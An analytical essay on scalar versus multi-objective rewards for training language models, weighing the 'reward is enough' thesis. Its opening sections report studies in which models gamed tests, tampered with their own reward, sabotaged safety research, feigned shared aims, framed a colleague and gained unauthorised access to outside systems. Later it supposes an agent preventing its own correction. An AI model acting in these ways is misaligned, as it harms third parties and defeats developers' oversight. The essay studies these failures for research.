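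### Reward hacking in current training

A checking program can be a poor proxy too. If the tests for a coding task have a loophole, a model can pass them without solving the problem. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to exploit such loopholes in the company's own training environments. The models then misbehaved in unrelated settings. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), they cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

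Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found that the models learned to exploit the tests in most conditions, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs whose scores they list, average misalignment across several evaluations ranged from about 2 to 15 per cent. Much of it came from one evaluation in which a model could frame a colleague for wrongdoing, which one model did 71 per cent of the time.

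Anthropic has since deliberately produced a more extreme case. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security exercises, the model attacked outside systems to get an answer key, which it never did before this training. It would also tamper with its own reward, and its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader. The model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader or when misconduct would not raise the score.

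This is close to what Vamplew and colleagues feared, since the model treated other people's interests as irrelevant to its score. But it is narrower than a paperclip maximiser's behaviour, as Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the task.

Real incidents are harder to explain. In an assessment published in 2026, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found that models had been reckless in narrowly pursuing a task and had used biased reasoning to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. Its earlier system cards, the safety reports published with new models, had described milder examples. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had called price-fixing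 unethical in a simulated business and then found excuses for it.

In a simulation based on one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause in the training data for the biased reasoning, and the behaviour did not become more common during reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues tentatively call reward hacking a plausible risk factor for recent security incidents, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

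### Several judges of the same quality

A common remedy for an inaccurate reward model is to combine the scores of several reward models in an ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported encouraging results with artificial labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and were more cautious.

The Google team pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times to produce 25 reward models. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the best-performing size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores differed much more on answers from a language model optimised against one of them. When two reward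 models with different pretraining scored the same 16 candidate answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

Ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single reward models, especially when the members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They did not stop reward hacking, because the members shared some errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers.

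Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe how shared errors limit an ensemble. If J judges have errors of equal size, with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is as useful as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2. The judges' scores also cannot reveal the errors they all share, because judges who make the same mistake agree with one another. Finding those errors takes some outside check on quality.

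Training with an ensemble of reward models still optimizes a single objective, but uses several estimates of it. Ensembles help, which is evidence that inaccurate estimates cause part of the reward gaming.

### Added objectives

Extra objectives help when they measure what the first one missed. In Safe RLHF, for example, training with a separate cost model reduced harm much more than training on a single overall preference. Anthropic likewise found that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test.

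An extra objective is less useful against reward gaming if it measures something other than the gaming. Golechha and colleagues trained their models on two scores, with a weight of 4 on passing the tests and 1 on laying out the reasoning correctly. The models still learned to exploit the tests, because neither score penalised doing so.

Correcting for a known flaw doesn't always work either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Adding a correction for length changed the model's win rate at a given distance from the starting model, but it did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

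A new objective can also become the easiest one to satisfy. When NVIDIA rewarded small models for brevity, their answers became shorter but less accurate. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better, so how the objectives depended on each other mattered, as well as how many there were.

Rubrics have many criteria, but one judge model often marks all of them. If that judge's errors on 20 equally weighted criteria have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the marks reduces error only about as much as averaging two independent marks would. A model that learns to sound authoritative could then raise its marks on most of the criteria at once. Even accurate marks can add up to a misleading total, as they did for the two answers about bicarbonate.

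### Too narrow or inaccurate

Repairing a reward without adding an objective can separate the two explanations. Jose and Stastny did this with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems, using a reward that depended on passing the tests. When the tests had loopholes, the model learned to exploit them almost every time, and its average score on ten measures of misalignment rose. There was no such rise when the researchers closed the loopholes, or in runs where the loopholes remained but the model never learned to use them. The number of objectives was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference.

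In another version, the loopholes stayed open but the prompt told the model that exploiting them was acceptable. The model exploited them, yet it scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to exploit loopholes. An inaccurate reward therefore doesn't fully explain the wider misbehaviour, which seems to depend partly on what the model already associates with cheating, presumably from pretraining.

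This last result is less certain, because Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts in their models. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

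The coding experiments are somewhat unfair to Vamplew and colleagues' argument, because good tests capture most of what a developer wants from a short program. An agent acting in the world can do harm in many more ways than a short program can. Vamplew and colleagues argue that specifying several objectives will usually be easier than designing one number that covers everything. If so, a single reward is dangerous mainly because it is more likely to be specified incorrectly.

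They also expect separate objectives to help an agent recognise an unfamiliar trade-off. Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that estimates the two separately could detect that it hasn't learned which trade-off people want, and then ask someone or shut down safely. This would be harder for a system that has learned only a combined score.

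None of the experiments above compares an agent that learns from separate scores with one that learns only from their sum. They provide good evidence that inaccurate rewards cause reward hacking, but much weaker evidence about whether an accurate single reward is dangerous.

### Correcting rewards through feedback

Silver and Sutton's answer in their 2025 chapter is to let users correct the reward. A neural network would combine signals from the environment into a single reward based on the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use those reports to adjust how it combined the signals. Silver has suggested that a system making too many paperclips could detect people's distress and change its behavior before it did serious damage.

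One safety researcher who works on agents of this kind objects that the chapter has no real plan for choosing rewards. Heart rate, profit and exam results are all dangerous goals for a very capable agent, which might force people to exercise or cheat on exams for them. If every available combination of goals is dangerous, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. User satisfaction is dangerous too, because an agent can raise it by deceiving or pressuring the user. A sufficiently capable agent might also foresee being corrected and act to prevent it, in which case feedback would come too late. The researcher thinks a safe reward probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to specify it.

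The objection applies less to today's language models, which get much of their behaviour from human text. For them, feedback can work as Silver and Sutton hope. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit of repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh judgements. Under their simplifying assumptions, *k* rounds add βd log *k* to the gold score, so four rounds would let training go four times as far before the score peaked. But they assume the fresh judgements are correct, and warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

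Feedback also can correct a fault only if people notice it. The model that Qi and colleagues trained behaved well whenever there was no clear grader, so a satisfied user might have had nothing to report. Replacing the single reward with separate ones for heart rate, sleep and steps would not solve this, since an agent could pursue all three in ways the user never sees.

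## Whether a final single number vindicates "reward is enough"

Developers of language models collect many scores, but they nearly always combine them into one number before the model learns from them. A defender of "reward is enough" can point out that this is the kind of signal the thesis requires. Vamplew and colleagues might then be right about how to design a reward but wrong about what a scalar reward can do.

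### The argument for vindication

Each training step makes one change to the model's parameters. Suppose one possible change would raise helpfulness by 2 points and lower safety by 1, and another would do the reverse. Any rule that chooses consistently between them amounts to an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. OpenAI added InstructGPT's objectives with fixed weights and multiplied two scores for GPT-5, Meta switched between two scores, and in distillation a teacher's probabilities imply a reward. In each case, the algorithm ended up with one number to improve, however many scores the developers started with. Silver and colleagues said in 2021 that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, so all these recipes seem to confirm their view.

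Silver and Sutton gave the idea a more flexible form in 2025. They concede that an agent pursuing one fixed signal doesn't look like a general-purpose assistant that people can steer, so they propose a neural network that keeps adapting the reward to the user's goal and feedback. In a footnote, they add that one can treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, and the network's output as an internal reward that helps the agent earn it. Both the agent and the network then have a scalar objective, however many signals the network takes as input.

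This argument conflates three questions: whether a scalar reward can express a goal, whether a scalar is a good way for people to specify that goal, and whether an agent's abilities arose from pursuing it. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about how abilities arise, and a scalar reward could exist for every goal without having produced any of the agent's abilities.

### Three answers to one prompt

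Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, each with a helpfulness score and a safety score from 0 to 10. A weighted sum gives helpfulness a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and safety a weight of 1 − w.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |

B never has the highest weighted sum, because A scores at least 5 when w is at least one half, and C scores at least 5 when w is at most one half. B comes first if the reward is instead the lower of the two scores.

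All three answers are on the Pareto front, the set of options where a gain on one objective requires a loss on another. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the failure geometrically. On a graph of the two scores, the weights set the slope of a straight line. If that line moves in from the top right, the first answer it touches has the highest weighted sum. B lies below the line joining A and C, where the front bends inwards, so the moving line always reaches A or C first.

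This limit applies to weighted sums, and a different scalar can avoid it. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a family of rules, set by a parameter p, that runs from the ordinary average (p = 1) to the lowest score (p = −∞). With equal weights, the formula is (½hᵖ + ½sᵖ)^(1/p). When p is one half, B scores 4 and the other two answers score 2.5, so even a mild departure from the average puts B first.

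*C-MORAL* (2026) reports an example from a language model that designs molecules. When trained on the plain average of several chemical property scores, the model improved the easy properties at the expense of others. Nonlinear rules for combining the scores kept every property within safe bounds over 300 training steps. Such rules need comparable scales, since the lower of two scores means little if one runs to 10 and the other to 100, so *C-MORAL* converts each property to a scale from 0 to 1.

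Nonlinear rules can also interfere with the training algorithm. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several that could in principle reach the inward parts of the front but conflicted with PPO in practice. PPO assumes the advantage stays fixed during an update, and a rule that keeps shifting weight to the worst objective breaks that assumption. Applying the formula to the scores of a finished answer, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, should avoid this conflict, because the algorithm then receives an ordinary reward.

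An agent can even learn without combining its scores into one number, at least in a game small enough to store whole vectors of scores. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compares three methods in a game where a submarine weighs the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it. A weighted sum struggled where the Pareto front bends inwards. Chebyshev scalarisation, which looks at the objective furthest from its ideal value, found several more solutions but still left large gaps. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the vectors and discards only those that another vector beats, found all but one of the solutions. It settled after 60,000 steps, while the other two methods kept learning until about 150,000. But somebody who wants a single submarine policy, or a single assistant, still has to choose among the trade-offs it finds.

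### Averages over many answers

B loses its advantage if only averages matter. An assistant that alternates between A and C averages 5 for helpfulness and 5 for safety, and both averages are higher than if it always gave B. The lower of its two averages is 5, even though every answer it gives scores 0 on either helpfulness or safety.

The right calculation depends on what the scores measure. Someone who receives a dangerous answer gains nothing from another user's safe refusal, so a developer has good reason to judge harm answer by answer. Computation can instead be judged in total, because what is saved on one answer can be used for another.

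Without a KL penalty in training, no reward for individual answers makes alternating between A and C the only best policy. Alternating earns the most only if A and C tie for the highest reward. Always giving A then earns just as much, but its average safety is 0. Similarly, no fixed weight picked out the best mixture under Safe RLHF's limit on average cost.

Choosing a reward takes more care for long tasks than for single answers. Suppose an agent takes two steps, has the same three options at each, and adds up two scores. Option A scores 10 and 0, B scores 4 and 4, and C scores 0 and 10. Choosing A and then C gives totals of 10 and 10, while choosing B twice gives 8 and 8. Rewarding the lower score at each step favours B twice, by 8 to 0. Rewarding the lower total at the end favours A and then C, by 10 to 8. The better reward is still a scalar, but calculating it requires a record of the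 whole task.

A nonlinear scalar is therefore enough when the goal concerns a finished answer, or a finished task that the scorer can see in full, but it is not always enough when the goal concerns averages across separate conversations.

### Conditions for a scalar reward

The reward hypothesis holds that a cumulative scalar reward can express every goal. Bowling and colleagues worked out when this is true. They define a history as a sequence of an agent's observations and actions, and treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories and gambles between them. Given their assumptions about what counts as a goal, a reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

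| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Serving both justice and mercy, if nothing makes them comparable |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Following majority preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged | Keeping average harm below a limit |
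| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Giving safety strict priority |
| Temporal indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step | Doing the same thing in every situation, no matter which thing |

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four axioms for choices under uncertainty, and these already guarantee one number for each complete history. One can then define the reward for a step as how much that step raises the value of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything the agent has done, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory might not be able to calculate it. The fifth axiom removes this dependence on the past.

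The first four axioms are enough in practice for a single answer, because a reward model takes the whole answer as input. The fifth matters more for an agent that works for months and whose early steps are no longer visible.

Having several objectives doesn't by itself violate any axiom, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues for animals. A fixed function can combine many drives into one scalar, and if hunger changes the value of food, the description of the animal's situation can include hunger. This weakens Vamplew and colleagues' argument from changing exchange rates. The paper treats drives that demand a minimum, rather than as much as possible, as harder cases because they violate independence.

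Strict priority, which researchers call lexicographic preference, shows how much can depend on chance. Suppose both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and helpfulness may only break ties between equally safe answers. The formula

11 × safety + helpfulness

ranks all finished answers correctly, since one point of safety outweighs any possible gain in helpfulness. On a continuous scale no scalar formula could do this. Each level of safety would need its own separate stretch of the number line, and the line has no room for that many.

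Even with whole-number scores, the formula can favour a gamble that risks an unsafe answer. An answer with 5 for helpfulness and 10 for safety scores 115. Suppose another approach usually produces a perfect answer, worth 120, but occasionally produces one with 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, worth 10. The formula favours this gamble whenever the chance of the unsafe answer is below 1 in 22. With a weight of 1,000 on safety, the threshold falls to 1 in 2,000, but no finite weight brings it to zero. In 1953, the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom, which leads to a utility with several dimensions instead of one.

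Vamplew and colleagues are right that a scalar cannot represent lexicographic preferences in general, but few developers would want such preferences. Nearly every useful answer carries some tiny risk, and an assistant that gave up any amount of helpfulness to reduce that risk would refuse almost everything. A very large weight on safety may describe what developers want better than strict priority does.

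### Goals that ordinary rewards cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by their expected total on each of several rewards. They prove that a single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, can produce the same ranking as such a rule only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

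The table applies this result to the helpfulness and safety scores. Its last column leaves out trivial cases, such as when the safety score is always lower.

| Rule | Scalar reward for each finished answer | Scalar reward if the rule applies to averages |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The weighted sum | The weighted sum |
| Lower of the two | The lower score | None |
| Strict priority for safety | A heavy weight on safety, if the scores are whole numbers and chance plays no part | None |
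| Helpfulness, once safety reaches a minimum | Helpfulness above the minimum, and a lower reward below it | None |

The proof requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, including poor ones. Skalse and Abate defend this standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. A weaker standard would require only that the reward make a particular policy optimal. Such a reward always exists if the policy always takes the same action in the same situation, but this doesn't help with the three answers, because the policy with the best averages alternates between answers.

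Silver and colleagues also said that a scalar reward can represent aversion to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed score of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher average. If there is only one final score, rewarding its square root captures this preference, because the guaranteed score earns 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. This fails when the score accumulates over many steps, because the square roots of separate rewards do not add up to the square root of their total. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, no Markovian reward reproduces the standard forms of risk aversion.

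They mention an exception for environments that branch like a tree, where different paths never meet again. They give it little weight, since designing the reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment. But a language model's answer has this structure, because two different openings can never become the same text. A reward model can also take the finished answer as its input. The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle for assistants than for robots. Silver and colleagues' definition is also broader than the one in these proofs, because it lets the environment, which supplies the reward, depend on the whole history.

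Other limits arise even with only one objective. Singh and Precup, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", also co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). That paper gives the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Similarly, a publisher might want an assistant to use British spelling in every answer or American spelling in every answer, and not mind which. A reward that scores each answer separately has to rate both spellings equally on every prompt, so switching between them earns as much as consistency. A scorer that saw all the answers together could penalise the switching.

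Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward when one exists. However, even if a goal has a suitable reward in each of several environments, no single reward may work in all of them.

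Richer signals can express more of these goals. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two situations and two actions, in which the agent should choose a different action in each situation. No Markovian reward ranks the policies correctly, but a nonlinear function of the total reward does. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that a vector reward can pick out any chosen set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues reply that gaining this extra power means breaking at least one of their axioms. Whether that is a defect depends on the goal. The publisher's request for consistent spelling is sensible even though it breaks the fifth axiom.

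### One objective with changing rewards

Reinforcement learning can still pursue goals about averages. Skalse and Abate sketch a method for any smooth function U of the average scores. If H is average helpfulness and S is average safety, training follows the gradient

∇U = (∂U/∂H) × ∇H + (∂U/∂S) × ∇S.

Each update uses a weighted sum, but the weights depend on the current averages. Suppose U is H × S. The weight on helpfulness is then S, and the weight on safety is H. A policy that gives A 80 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent averages 8 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, so safety counts four times as much as helpfulness, and training shifts the policy towards C. The best policy gives A and C half the time each, for a U of 25, compared with 16 for always giving B.

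This optimiser has one number to improve throughout, but no fixed reward for an answer would lead to the same result. The argument for vindication overlooks this difference. The 2021 thesis is about a single reward that the agent accumulates from its actions, which is a much stronger requirement than a single objective for a whole policy.

The multiplier in Safe RLHF also changes during training, so the ranking of two unchanged answers can reverse. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* likewise proposes adjusting the weights during training to reach trade-offs that fixed weights miss.

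A defender can reply that a changing reward is still a reward. Silver and colleagues allow environments that change over time, and the network that Silver and Sutton propose would keep revising its output. But some further aim has to determine how the reward changes, and the thesis then depends on whether that aim is itself a scalar reward. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the aim is the user's satisfaction, which could be a scalar reward if a single number captures what the user wants. In Safe RLHF, the aim includes a limit on average cost, so a defender would have to exclude such an aim from the definition of a goal, as Bowling and colleagues do.

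### Specifying and correcting goals

Even when a suitable scalar exists, people have to find it and recognise when they have got it wrong. Abel and colleagues separate the question of what a task is from that of which signal conveys it to a learner, and they suggest treating reward as an answer only to the second. Developers can therefore think about a task in terms of several qualities and still give the model one number.

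The final number is hard to interpret on its own. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) asks what a reward of 7 means, and treats rewards as symbols that must represent something, such as a preference between policies.

Combining accurate scores can also cause failures. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how fixed weights hide differences between the separate scores and steer training towards whichever quality is easiest to improve or is rewarded most often. The model can then get stuck using a shortcut even if each score measures what it should. Better measurement would fix the inaccurate reward models and faulty tests described in the previous section, but it would not fix this problem.

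Vamplew and colleagues want people to review an agent's decisions and choose the right repair. If the agent made a bad trade-off, they could select another policy it has already learned. If it misjudged the effect of an action on one objective, it would need more training. If the designers had left out an objective, they would have to change the system itself. A low total reward doesn't distinguish between these faults. A single reward also explains little to users, who learn only that the chosen action had the highest expected reward.

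Developers who keep separate scores for their own use, as Meta and OpenAI did, get some of these benefits without giving the model a vector reward. A defender of scalar reward can accept this as sound engineering, but doing so concedes a lot, because the people steering the system would still depend on the separate scores.

### The origin of the abilities

The existence of a final number is weak evidence about where a model's abilities came from. If it were enough to vindicate the thesis, any optimised system would vindicate it too, such as a route planner that minimises travel time. Counting prediction as reward maximisation raises the same difficulty. Silver and colleagues distinguish their thesis from optimisation in general, which can maximise any signal but doesn't specify how an agent interacts with its environment.

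A defender of the hypothesis can reasonably limit the argument to the stages in which a model acts and gets a score, but then it matters less that the score is a single number. DeepSeek-R1-Zero supports the hypothesis because it began to check its own work when its reward, a sum of two parts, measured only correct answers and the use of tags. This evidence would be just as strong if the algorithm had kept the two parts separate, and no stronger if DeepSeek had used correctness alone.

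Vamplew and colleagues raise a similar objection about brains. They argue that even if neuroscientists found a signal that combined all of an animal's drives, we should think of it as "hard-coded" to achieve multiple objectives. The same could apply to the total score on a medical rubric, since the designers put the separate aims into it. One could reply that the many objectives may serve a single aim, as animal drives serve reproductive fitness. For example, a company might choose all its criteria to keep customers satisfied. But the model would still learn only from the criteria.

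Rewards made of many parts also resemble the approach that "Reward is enough" argued against, which gives each ability its own objective. Silver and colleagues object partly because such objectives describe what an ability does without explaining why an agent needs it. For example, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten, and a separate objective of classifying crocodiles leaves that reason out.

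The same objection applies to some rewards for assistants. NVIDIA's annotators rated coherence and correctness, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in the intended language, and DeepMind gave Sparrow 23 rules. When developers combine such scores using weights they chose, they do by hand some of the integration that a single goal was supposed to produce.

The resemblance is only partial, because many of these scores concern conduct rather than abilities. A rule against giving financial advice, for example, doesn't teach a model to understand finance. A model could also acquire a new ability while learning to satisfy a long list of criteria. It might learn to look up drug interactions because doing so improved its scores for safe and accurate advice, even though no criterion mentioned looking anything up. That would support the hypothesis if the model had lacked the ability before training.
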